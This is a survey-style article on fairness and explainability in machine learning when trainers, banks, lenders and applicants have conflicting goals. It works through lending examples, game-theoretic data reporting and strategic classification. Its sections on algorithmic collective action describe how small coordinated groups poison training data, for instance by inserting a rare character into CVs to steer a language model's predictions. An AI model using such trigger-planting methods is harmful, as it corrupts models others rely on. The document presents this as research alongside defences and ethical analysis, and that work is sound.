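# Fair and explainable machine learning when trainers, data providers and customers want different things

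## The parties, their goals and the methods that assume they agree

Machine learning fits a statistical model to past records to predict new cases. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these predictions to make decisions about people, and two fields of research address the resulting complaints. Researchers in fair machine learning measure how a model treats different groups and develop ways to train models that treat them more evenly. Explainable machine learning provides methods for explaining why a model reached a particular result, mostly for models too complicated for anyone to read directly.

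Many of the standard tools for fair and explainable machine learning date from 2016 to 2018 and suit a single honest developer who holds the data, trains the model and checks it, an arrangement that is rare in real systems. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that earlier work "implicitly assumes" one entity in charge, although separate organisations now train and audit models, each with its own goals. Advice on balancing accuracy against fairness is then of little use unless all of those organisations want the balance it recommends.

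### One loan, five parties

A credit-scoring system involves most of the difficulties. The trainer builds the scoring model and is responsible for its fairness and explanations. Banks are the data providers, supplying records of past loans to train the model. The customer is a lender that licenses the model and uses its scores to grant or refuse credit. Applicants are the people the model scores. An auditor, working for a regulator, a customer or the public, tests the model from outside.

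| Party | What it wants | What it alone knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Licence fees, an accurate model, secrecy about its method, no fines | The model, and which tests it ran and dropped | The model, the explanations, the version an auditor sees |
| Data provider (a bank) | A reward for its records, and no help to rivals | How it collected the records and what it left out | Which records it hands over, and whether they are true |
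| Customer (the lender) | Profitable loans, cheap scores, no liability for discrimination | Its margins and its own borrowers' later conduct | The cut-off score, the inputs, the choice of trainer |
| Applicant | The loan, or a usable reason for the refusal | Their true circumstances and what it would cost to alter them | What they report and, within limits, how they behave |
| Auditor | A defensible verdict at low cost, and further work | Which cases it will test | The audit set (the cases on which it asks for decisions) and the verdict |

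In US mortgage lending, the trainer and the customer are separate firms. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that lenders now price loans on either of two competing credit scores, FICO or VantageScore 4.0, and that 37 per cent of the applications processed by the mortgage financier Fannie Mae's underwriting software in September 2026 included a VantageScore. A customer that cannot change the model still has some influence over the result. According to Bank of America Securities, cited in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026), pulling files from two credit agencies raises consumers' scores, whichever model computes them.

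Data providers have their own costs. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives the example of financial institutions that pool records to catch fraud, and assumes that they need a reward for taking part and a reason to submit true data. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance, that roles can also overlap among a similar set of parties. A bank that supplies records may also buy the finished score, and it competes for borrowers with the other banks that do the same.

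### Measures of fairness

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and that the model decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 72 | 35 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 3 | 5 |
| All approvals | 75 | 40 |

The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Here it is 35 percentage points, because group A's rate is 75 per cent and group B's is 40. A model with no gap satisfies demographic parity. US employment guidelines instead use a ratio, the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's (cited in Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*). Group B's rate is 53 per cent of group A's, which is below that threshold.

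The gap in approval rates doesn't account for who would repay. Even a perfect model, approving exactly the people who would repay, would accept 80 of group A and 50 of group B, a gap of 30 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this objection to demographic parity and adds a more serious one, that a lender can close the gap by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The paper proposes comparing only the people who would repay. The share of them that the model approves is called the true-positive rate. Here it is 72 of 80 in group A (90 per cent) and 35 of 50 in group B (70 per cent). Equal opportunity requires the two rates to match. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among those who would default, which here are 15 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B.

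Hardt and colleagues assume a set of records with each person's features, group and outcome, and use them to build and test the predictor. Computing the parity gap requires true decisions and true group labels, and checking for equal true-positive rates also requires repayment outcomes. In the loan system, the decisions come from the trainer's model, the group labels from applicants and the outcomes from banks, and nobody has outcomes for people whom every lender refused. Anyone who supplies some of this data, or picks which applicants to count, can change the result. Using either measure therefore means assuming that everyone who supplies the data wants the true figure.

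### Training under a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint is a limit, imposed in training, on how much a chosen statistic may differ between groups. Agarwal and colleagues gave a general method for it. The trainer solves

minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c,

where Q is a lottery over candidate models, err(Q) is its expected error rate, μ(Q) lists group averages such as approval rates, and M and c encode which differences matter and how large they may be.

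The model in the table makes 31 mistakes in 200 decisions, an error rate of 15.5 per cent, and has a gap of 35 points. Suppose the only alternative has an error rate of 20.5 per cent and a gap of 5 points, and the limit on the gap is 20 points. The best lottery then uses each model for a random half of the applicants, which gives an expected gap of 20 points and an expected error rate of 18 per cent.

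The algorithm finds such a lottery by simulating a game between two players. One picks models, and the other sets a penalty for each unit of violation and raises it as long as the models break the limit. In the example, the penalty settles at one-sixth of a point of error per point of gap, at which the second model's 5 extra points of error exactly offset its 30 fewer points of gap. This is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. But both players are routines in the trainer's software, and the records they use do not change during the game.

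Anyone who buys a model because of such a limit should check what the limit refers to. The method compares each group with the overall average, not with the other groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, warns users of one version in the AIF360 toolkit that two groups may differ by up to twice the limit they enter. A trainer can therefore truthfully report a limit of 10 points and deliver a model with a gap of 20 points between two groups.

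Agarwal and colleagues allow a margin for sampling error because the training records are only a sample of the population. The margin does not cover a bank withholding its worst loans or applicants altering their files once they know the rule. When applicants do this, a constrained model can end up with a larger gap than an unconstrained one (a fairness reversal). The method also assumes that the trainer wants to run it, and a customer who sees only scores cannot easily confirm this.

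### Explanations of single decisions

A post-hoc explanation is an account of one decision, computed after the fact from a model that is not itself readable. The arithmetic is easier to follow on a model that is:

score = 400 + 4 × income in thousands of pounds + 10 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments,

with a loan for anyone who reaches 560. An applicant with an income of £30,000, two years in her job and one missed payment scores 500, and the lender refuses her.

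Feature attributions divide a result among the inputs. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, measures how much the expected score changes as each is added, and averages those changes. For a linear model with independent inputs, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant earns £40,000, with five years in the job and half a missed payment, and scores 590, then income accounts for −40 points, time in the job for −30 and the missed payment for −20, which together make up the 90 points between her score and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of representing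 missing features, only this division meets three conditions: the parts add up to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Suppose a less readable model gives the applicant 480, 500 and 520 at incomes of £25,000, £30,000 and £35,000, but only 620 at £80,000. A line fitted to all four points with equal weights rises by about 2.4 points per £1,000. LIME aims to match the model near the original file, so it puts nearly all the weight on the three close points and reports a rise of near 4 points per £1,000.

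A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. The same is true of this applicant, because £15,000 more income closes the 60-point shortfall. Six more years in the job would also close it, as would a clean payment record together with £5,000 more income. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal but leave open how to measure its size, and they note that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than a single one.

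All three methods leave choices to whoever runs them. Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind a doctor who reads the symptoms behind a prediction of flu and decides whether to trust it, a case where nobody gains from a misleading list. LIME assumes that the operator sets the weights to get a faithful picture. SHAP assumes that the operator picks the comparison population in good faith and runs the method on the model that made the decision. The usefulness of a counterfactual depends on whether the provider is willing to name a change within the applicant's reach, and whether the lender keeps to the same rule when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues recognized that these interests conflict. They list trade secrets and the fear of gaming among firms' reasons for saying little, and they offer counterfactuals as a compromise because a firm can give one without revealing how the model works.

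### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Whether this freedom does harm depends on who has it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the system to be as good as possible, and adversarial when the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. Debugging is cooperative, since an engineer who runs SHAP to find out why the model scores pensioners oddly has no reason to mislead herself. When a bank refuses a loan, the context is adversarial. The applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, and the bank expects this. Because post-hoc methods allow several defensible explanations of the same decision, the bank can give the one that is hardest to contest.

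Bordt and colleagues call medical diagnosis cooperative "to a degree", because a company that builds a skin-cancer detector will work closely with the doctors who use it. But if a patient sues over a missed tumour, the detector's explanation becomes evidence, and the company has an interest in what it contains. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) analyses this kind of partial agreement mathematically. It considers a system that profits from a biased model but loses users if the bias is too great, so the system and its users still have some interests in common. The paper's algorithms detect when there is enough common interest to make an accurate model possible, and work out how a user should alter the data they provide to get one.

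The same tool can be used in both kinds of context. Influence functions estimate which training records mattered most for a prediction, and developers first used them mainly for debugging. Researchers then proposed using them to price data, which gives a data provider a reason to inflate its own scores. Yadav (2025), in *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that such manipulation is computationally feasible.

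The scheme of Bordt and colleagues is too coarse for the loan system in one respect. They treat a system's developer and its user as a single "creator", reasoning that their interests typically align. The trainer and the lender agree on many things, above all the need for accuracy, but they disagree about the price, who pays if a regulator finds discrimination, and how much the lender may learn about the model's weaknesses before signing.

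### Error, trade-off and attack

Many unfair or badly explained decisions involve no conflict of goals. A rough test is to imagine one well-meaning owner taking over all five roles. That would remove the conflicts, and any problems that remained would need a different remedy.

Mistakes would remain even if all the parties wanted the same thing. Engineers who consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm often build that preference into the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) find in two applications that training with a neutral penalty and adjusting the predictions afterwards works better, because the weighted penalty can reduce how much the model learns from the data. They analyse the problem as a failure of incentives, but no party profits from it, and an engineer who hears of it will want to fix it.

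Technical trade-offs would also remain. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) examines every pair of five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement) and gives examples of harm in each. For instance, the standard method of private training limits how much any single record can influence the model. Records from under-represented groups tend to have the most influence, so the limit affects them most and the model becomes less accurate for those groups.

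In lending, the main trade-off is between fairness and profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to model a lender that profits only on people with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. The lender keeps 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit with one cut-off for all races, 92.8 per cent with equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent with equalized odds and 69.8 per cent with demographic parity. Even an honest lender would face these losses, but they create a conflict of interest when the party that bears them also chooses the fairness measure or reports the test. Hardt and colleagues saw the lost profit as a good incentive, since a firm that loses money through poor predictions can invest in better ones. When trainer and customer are separate, however, the lender loses the money and the trainer is the one who can improve the predictions, so the incentive depends on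 the contract between them.

Outside attackers are a separate case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish accidental failures from those an adversary causes, for example by poisoning training records, and define the adversary as anyone who wishes to disrupt the system. *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources* (Shao, 2024) likewise distinguishes attackers from strategic individuals and self-interested data collectors. A trainer can try to lock attackers out, but not banks and applicants, because the system is useless without them. Banks and applicants mostly do not want the system to fail, and better terms can change what they do. The data alone may not show which problem a trainer has. A wrong income figure can be a typing mistake, sabotage, or a strategic response, meaning a change that a party makes because it knows or guesses how the model will use the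 data.

### Games in which one side moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader makes a binding choice, and a follower sees it and then responds. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible choice, then picks the choice that gives the leader the best outcome after that response.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes the version in which applicants are the followers. The leader announces a decision rule f without seeing the features x of a randomly drawn applicant. The applicant sees the rule, then submits the features x̂ that maximise the value of the decision minus the cost of changing x to x̂. The leader wants the rule that minimises the expected loss between the truth about x and the decision f(x̂). Ordinary training is the special case where x̂ = x, so the data do not depend on the rule.

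Suppose that everyone with a true score of 560 or more would repay a loan and nobody else would. A loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and each point of cosmetic improvement costs £25, so nobody will buy more than 40 points. If the trainer announces a cut-off of 560, everyone with a true score of 520 or more gets a loan. If the trainer anticipates this and announces 600 instead, applicants with true scores of 560 or more can still reach the cut-off, but for anyone below 560 the improvement would cost more than the loan is worth. The trainer then lends to everyone who would repay and nobody else, but good borrowers with true scores between 560 and 600 each spend up to £1,000 on cosmetic improvement.

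The higher cut-off makes sense only against gaming, where applicants change their features without changing the outcome. Podimata distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement. An applicant who learns to pay her bills on time has become a better risk, and the lender should want to encourage her. The model also assumes that the leader knows how much effort or money applicants need to change their features, and that applicants know the rule fully, which Podimata notes they seldom do. Finally, it assumes that the trainer moves first, which isn't really true if the trainer can quietly replace its rule after announcing it.

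The order of moves is open to choice. In the game of Yaghini and colleagues, a regulator may publish its limit before the trainer builds a model, or the trainer may release a model first and the regulator then reacts. A trainer can also be a follower and a leader at once, following the regulator that set the limit while leading the applicants who will adapt to its model.

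## Collecting data from providers with a stake in the model

A trainer that gets loan records from a bank can seldom check them with the borrowers. If the model will affect the bank's business, the bank has a reason to shape what it hands over, and a sensible trainer will read the records with that in mind. How much the trainer can still learn depends on how much its goals differ from the bank's.

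### Reports that the trainer cannot check

Suppose a bank earns a fee for every borrower it refers to the lender, so it would like the scoring model to be somewhat more lenient than its own loan records justify. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* treats this kind of situation as a game. The data provider holds a private dataset and sends the trainer a report about it, which may be a doctored version of the dataset. Reports are free to make, and the trainer cannot verify them. The trainer knows which datasets are likely and what the provider wants, so it works out what the report probably means and then chooses a model.

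In the simplest version, the model has one parameter between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more lenient lending. Training on the provider's true records would give w\*. The trainer wants to deploy w\*, while the provider wants w\* + b. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the value it wants and the value the trainer deploys. Before receiving the report, the trainer considers every w\* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

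Full honesty cannot last in this game. If the trainer took reports at face value, a bank whose records justify 0.5 would submit records that justify 0.5 + b. A trainer that expected this would subtract b, and the bank would then exaggerate further. A vaguer report can survive, because it leaves no room for a small exaggeration. Suppose the bank reports only "low" when w\* is below some cutoff t and "high" when it is above. After "low", the trainer does best to deploy the average of the values between 0 and t, which is t/2. After "high", it deploys (1 + t)/2. For the bank to keep to this arrangement, a bank exactly at the cutoff must have no preference between the two reports, so the value it wants must lie halfway between the two values on offer:

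t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

The cutoff has to be above zero, so informative reporting is possible only if b is less than ¼. For b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the trainer deploys 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. A bank whose records justify 0.2 would like the trainer to deploy 0.3. It still reports "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

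When b is smaller, the bank can use more than two reports. The paper gives a formula for the maximum number of reports. The width of each range determines the trainer's error.

| Gap b | Distinct reports | Cutoffs | Values deployed | Trainer's mean squared error, as a share of its error with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 37% |
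| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 100% |

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, so the trainer learns least from the reports that favour the bank. The bank's expected loss is b² higher than the trainer's. When b = 0.1, the bank's expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the bank could commit to handing over its true records. The bank would therefore gain from letting someone verify its data. Even when b is small, the parties may not communicate at all, because there is always another equilibrium in which the bank sends the same report whatever its records contain and the trainer ignores it.

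The argument goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an informed party who sends a costless message, known as cheap talk, to a decision-maker. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* replaces the informed party's knowledge with a dataset and the decision with a trained model. This works because datasets that would train the same model are interchangeable. With b = 0.1, the bank can send the "high" report by submitting any records that would produce a trained value above 0.3, and the trainer deploys 0.65 whichever records it receives. In studies of poisoned data, the trainer usually trains on the corrupted records as they stand instead.

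A provider can report more honestly when the model has several parameters. In one of the paper's examples, honest training gives income and credit score a weight of one-third each, and the provider would like both weights to be 0.1 higher. The parties disagree about the total weight but agree about how the two features compare, so the provider has no reason to lie about the comparison. If the trainer regards the total and the comparison as independent, there is an equilibrium in which the provider reveals the comparison exactly and is vague only about the total. If the trainer's beliefs are equally spread in every direction around their average, some informative reporting is possible however large b is. For arbitrary beliefs, finding the provider's best report is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If a bank wants leniency across the board, a trainer could reasonably trust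 its figures on borrowers' relative risk more than its overall default rate.

The paper's experiments use four datasets, including credit approvals and loans from the Prosper lending platform, with two kinds of model for each. Strategic reporting gave the provider a better average result in all eight combinations, but in seven of them the gain was smaller than the spread between trials. When the researchers added noise to the training, providers of census data almost never gained. The baseline in these comparisons is a trainer that ignores the report, so they don't measure how much worse the trainer does than it would with honest records. The theory also requires both parties to know b and the likely range of datasets. Estimating b may be the hardest part for a trainer that buys data from a dozen banks, each with its own reasons for wanting a particular model.

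### Paying for true records

Since the trainer pays for data, it can try to make dishonest data earn less, but the obvious payment rules make it earn more. If the trainer pays by the record, a bank can submit every record three times. Copies can also raise payments based on a dataset's diversity or the information it adds. Paying for accuracy on a validation set (cases held back from training to test the model) encourages providers who know the set to submit only the records that help on it. If a bank knows that the test cases are all salaried city workers, it can earn more by leaving out its self-employed borrowers, and the model then gets worse for them.

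*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* therefore bases the reward on a validation set that providers never see. The value of a dataset D is

v(D) = log p(T\* | D) − log p(T\*),

where T\* is the hidden validation set, p(T\* | D) is the probability that the model gives to those cases after training on D, and p(T\*) is the probability it gave them beforehand. Data earn more the less surprising they make the hidden cases.

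A small example shows why a data provider benefits from honesty. The hidden set contains one borrower, and the model starts by treating every default rate as equally likely, so it gives her a 50 per cent chance of default. The bank has eight records, one of them a default. If it reports them honestly, the model's estimate falls to 20 per cent, which is also what the bank should believe.

| What the bank submits | Predicted chance of default | Value if she repays | Value if she defaults | Value the bank expects |
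|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight records | 20% | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Each record three times | 15% | 0.526 | −1.179 | 0.185 |
| Only the seven repaid loans | 11% | 0.575 | −1.504 | 0.159 |

If the bank knew that the hidden borrower had repaid, it would leave out the default and collect 0.575 instead of 0.470. Because it doesn't know, it has to allow for the large penalty if she defaults, and the honest submission has the highest expected value. Copying fails for the same reason, since the model treats the copies as new evidence and becomes too confident. Paying for accuracy would not favor the honest submission, even with a hidden set, because all three submissions lead the model to predict that she will repay.

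### Sharing the reward among several providers

A trainer with several providers also wants to pay less for records that duplicate someone else's. The paper does this by applying the Shapley value, which SHAP uses for features, to providers. Suppose bank A's and bank B's records are worth 6 each on their own but only 8 together, because many borrowers use both banks. Whichever bank joins first adds 6 and the other adds 2, so each receives the average, 4. If the banks had no borrowers in common and their records were worth 12 together, each would receive 6.

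After this step, honesty still maximises a bank's expected reward, with the added condition that the other banks are honest too. The reward is an average, over groups of providers, of a group's value with the bank's data minus its value without it. The bank's submission affects only the first value, which honesty maximises in expectation when the other banks are honest, so it is an equilibrium for every bank to be honest. With Shapley values, the rewards add up to the value of the pooled data, so no other equilibrium gives the group a higher expected total.

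These results depend on strong assumptions:

- All parties accept the same Bayesian model, meaning one that starts from stated probabilities and updates them with data, and the hidden cases really do follow it. The paper leaves other kinds of model to future work.
- A trusted mediator holds the hidden set and calculates the rewards. In the loan system the obvious candidate is the trainer, which pays the rewards and so gains by understating them.
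- Each provider submits one dataset under one name. A bank that could pose as two banks falls outside the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only what the provider earns from the scheme. The paper shows that a provider who misreports should expect to lose at least as much reward as any other provider loses, which discourages spoiling data just to climb the ranking. But a bank that competes with the others for borrowers may accept a smaller reward if the shared model becomes less useful to them, and the bank that earns referral fees may accept a smaller reward in return for more lenient scores. Small distortions also reduce the reward very little. In the example above, submitting every record three times lowers the bank's expected reward by only 4 per cent. If providers have a large stake in the model, the trainer would have to pay them enough to outweigh it.

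The hidden set also affects how much providers earn for data about different groups. If it contains few self-employed borrowers, providers will earn little for records about them, however honestly they report them. So a trainer that wants the model to work for a small group needs to represent that group well in the hidden set.

In the experiments, one of three providers tried honesty and five kinds of manipulation: submitting half its data, adding errors to the outcomes, tripling the data, adding mislabelled invented cases and blurring the inputs. The tasks included predicting heart disease from 990 patient records and the output of a power plant from 9,568 readings. Honesty earned the most in every main test, but no longer did so reliably when the researchers added enough noise to the outcomes in the hidden validation set. Submitting half the data or noisy data could then earn more, because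 it led to less confident predictions, which fitted the noisy outcomes better. A trainer that uses this rule therefore needs clean validation data, which it may not have. None of the datasets came from lending, and the provider tried only these five manipulations rather than searching for the most profitable one.

Two practical changes weaken the scheme. If the trainer caps the reward to stay within a budget, honest data may only tie for the highest reward. In one test with a cap, tripled data earned as much as honest data. If the trainer has no validation set of its own, it can hold back part of each provider's data and use it to test the others. It must exclude a provider's own held-back records when calculating that provider's reward, because otherwise the provider can arrange for one part of its data to predict the other. Even with this exclusion, a dishonest provider can reduce everyone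 else's reward by contributing bad test cases, as happened in the experiments when a provider added invented records.

### Contributors who act together

Much training data comes from thousands of individuals, each with too few records to change a model or earn much. They can have more influence by agreeing on what to submit. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group has to be to influence the model. In their setup, a share α of the contributors edit their records according to a common rule, and the trainer trains on the mixture of edited and unedited records.

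The group might, for example, try to make the model connect a harmless mark with a favourable label. Freelancers could put an unusual character in their CVs and label themselves "software developer". Success, S(α), is the proportion of people in the whole population whom the model would give the favourable label if they carried the mark. For a trainer that finds the best classifier for its data, the guarantee is

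S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × Δ,

where ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the mark. Δ measures resistance: among ordinary records with the mark, it is the largest amount by which the favourable label is less likely than the most likely label. It can be at most 1. For a trainer whose classifier falls short of the best, the guarantee is weaker, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in a 2024 revision.

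If 5,000 of a million records come from the group, α is 0.5 per cent. If one ordinary record in 10,000 carries the mark and Δ is 1, the worst case, the formula guarantees success for at least 98 per cent of people. Only about 100 ordinary records then have the mark, against 5,000 edited ones that all carry the favourable label. With 1,000 members, the formula still guarantees success for 90 per cent. But if one ordinary record in 100 already had the mark, even 5,000 members would have no guarantee. A small group succeeds by choosing a mark that hardly anyone else uses, so that its members supply nearly all the evidence about what the mark means.

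Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group of data providers could steer a language model that predicts IT skills, using nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. The group inserted a rare dash-like character after every 20 words in its CVs and changed their skill labels. It consistently controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 CVs. Longer training made the model easier to steer.

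Borrowers would find this harder than freelancers, because the bank supplies the label in a loan record, which is whether the loan was repaid. A group that cannot change labels can add the mark only to the records of members who already have the favourable outcome. In the CV experiment, such a group had to mark about 10 per cent of the CVs with the target skill, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill, to get the skill reliably onto the list of predictions. Even then, it could not reliably make the skill the top prediction. Banks control both the features and the outcomes in their records, so a few banks acting together would find it easier than their borrowers.

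A group can also try to make the model ignore a feature, such as a sensitive demographic one. Its members submit their real features with the label that would be most likely if the sensitive feature were unknown. If knowing that feature changes the probability of any label by at most 1 percentage point on average, the paper's formula requires the group to supply about 17 per cent of the data to guarantee that 90 per cent of predictions ignore it. This is far more than the freelancers needed, because the group cannot pick a rare mark and has to outweigh ordinary records throughout the data. Members also need to know which labels are likely in the general population, which they can estimate by pooling their records.

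*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) extends the use of pooled records with success guarantees that a group can calculate for itself before it acts. It also covers groups that want to break an existing link between a mark and a label.

Recruiting members is also difficult, because people who don't join may benefit too. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, a person joins when the group's success rate, S(α), is greater than c/(1 − γ), where c is the cost of joining and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders receive. If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get three-quarters of the benefit, nobody has a reason to join until the group already succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. An organiser would have to pay or persuade the early members.

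### Mistakes and rival groups

The first results assumed that one group acts alone and that all its members follow instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 60 per cent. A group with 0.25 per cent of the data and a tenth of its members making mistakes did better than one with 0.5 per cent and four-tenths making mistakes. The larger group still had more members following the instructions, so the faulty records themselves must have lowered its success rate.

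Groups with different aims can also undermine each other by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups that marked CVs with different characters to promote different jobs. Each group succeeded almost every time when acting alone, but success could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted. The researchers traced one such conflict to the software that converts text into units for the model, which treated the groups' two rare characters as the same one. Neither group could have seen this without access to that software. With a pair of more common characters, the groups did not interfere with each other.

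Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived a guarantee for any number of groups, which weakens as more of the other groups' records carry the same mark with a different label. Their later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), adjusts for the limited size of real datasets and covers the case of equally large groups. If four groups each control 10 per cent of the data and attach the same label to the same mark, they have the strength of one group with 40 per cent. If they use unrelated marks, each has only the strength of its own 10 per cent. If they attach different labels to the same mark, they cancel one another out and none has a guarantee.

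The 2026 paper also tested its guarantees on trained models. Models built from decision trees did at least as well as guaranteed in all 60 test set-ups, half of which used US census data. Logistic regression, a simpler method, fell short in two of its 60. The formula guaranteed nothing in 17 of the 60 set-ups and so could not fail there, which weakens the support these results give.

### Private training as a defence

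Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's record can change the result of training. In the common method, the trainer caps the influence of each record at every step and then adds random noise. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) showed that this protection also weakens organised groups that edit their records to influence the model, because the cap reduces the effect of each edited record and the noise obscures what remains. They trained models on CVs, two image datasets and bank marketing records at six levels of privacy. On every dataset, a group needed a larger share of the data to succeed when privacy was stronger.

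This defence makes the trainer's model less accurate. In the experiments on CVs and on one of the image sets, a privacy setting strong enough to stop a sizeable group made the model much less accurate. Solanki and colleagues warn that a firm could use privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, although they found no evidence of any firm doing so. Members of a group may also want some privacy, since weak protection makes it easier to identify who took part.

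As in Cresswell's example, accuracy tends to fall most for under-represented groups. The trainer cannot easily tell an organised campaign from a small community whose finances really are unusual, so it reduces the influence of both.

### When pressure is legitimate

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because the group's members are pursuing their own interests against a firm with different ones. Gig workers, for instance, have little other influence over the software that ranks them. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object to calling such people attackers and the firm a defender, since those words assume that the system is good for everyone. They add that not all collective action is beneficial and that some people could misuse the same methods.

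The mathematics of a campaign is the same whatever its motive, so a campaign has to be justified by what its members submit and who loses out. In an example from Battiloro and colleagues, a city uses a model to choose climate projects for each neighbourhood. Residents of a waterfront area measure the water entering their homes, interview their neighbours, and word their submissions alike so that the model recommends rain gardens. They are steering the model, but they are also giving it true information that it lacked. Other neighbourhoods may lose out if the budget is fixed, but they can collect their own evidence.

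A hidden character in a CV contains no information about skill. If employers interview only the ten highest-ranked candidates, every marked CV that enters the list pushes out someone who may be better qualified and did not know about the campaign. In lending, borrowers who found a mark that raised their scores would get some loans they could not repay. The lender would lose money and might charge other borrowers more, and the borrowers who defaulted would also be worse off. Banks that coordinated their records to favour their own customers could not justify it by claiming to be the weaker party. Contributors can also deliberately corrupt data to make a model less fair, and a fairness constraint that relies on the same data may not reveal the corruption.

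Erasing a sensitive feature is harder to judge. If a lender's model penalises applicants for their postcode, a campaign to make it ignore postcodes may correct an injustice that the trainer does not want to fix. But its members do this by submitting some false labels, and the model may become less accurate for people who never agreed to the change. The case for such a campaign is stronger if its members first asked the trainer to remove the feature and the trainer refused.

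Trainers have reason to address the grievance as well as the edited data. A trainer that only filters out unusual records will discard some true ones, including the evidence from the waterfront. A flood report based on measurements looks the same in the training data as an invented one, so trainers can only tell them apart by checking some of the homes.

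## Setting a fairness constraint when applicants respond to it

Even if every bank provides accurate records, those records describe people who applied before the new model existed. Later applicants know or guess what the model rewards, and some will change their applications to suit it. A fairness constraint that holds on the old records may then fail on the new applications.

### How an applicant responds to a published rule

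*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books do better at school, so the number of books at home should help a school predict who will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school uses this number can raise it by buying books they don't read.

In their Stackelberg game, the institution's rule f gives every profile the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with true profile x who presents a profile y, at a cost c(x, y), receives

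f(y) − c(x, y).

Her best response is the profile that maximizes her payoff. If the rule already accepts her, she changes nothing. Otherwise she moves to the accepted profile that costs least to reach, but only if the move costs less than 2, the difference in payoff between acceptance and rejection. The institution's payoff is the share of decisions that match applicants' true profiles, so it gains nothing from the unread books.

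The difficulty of the institution's problem depends on the form of the applicants' costs for changing their features. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for "separable" costs, which have the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₂ depends only on where the applicant ends up and c₁ only on where she starts. With enough examples, the method can get as close to the best possible accuracy as the institution likes. For general costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. They also tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate and the spammers did little gaming.

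*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because they imply that, for any two profiles, moving from one to the other is free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has a high income and a new job, and another has a low income and ten years in the same job, at least one of them could take on the other's profile at no cost.

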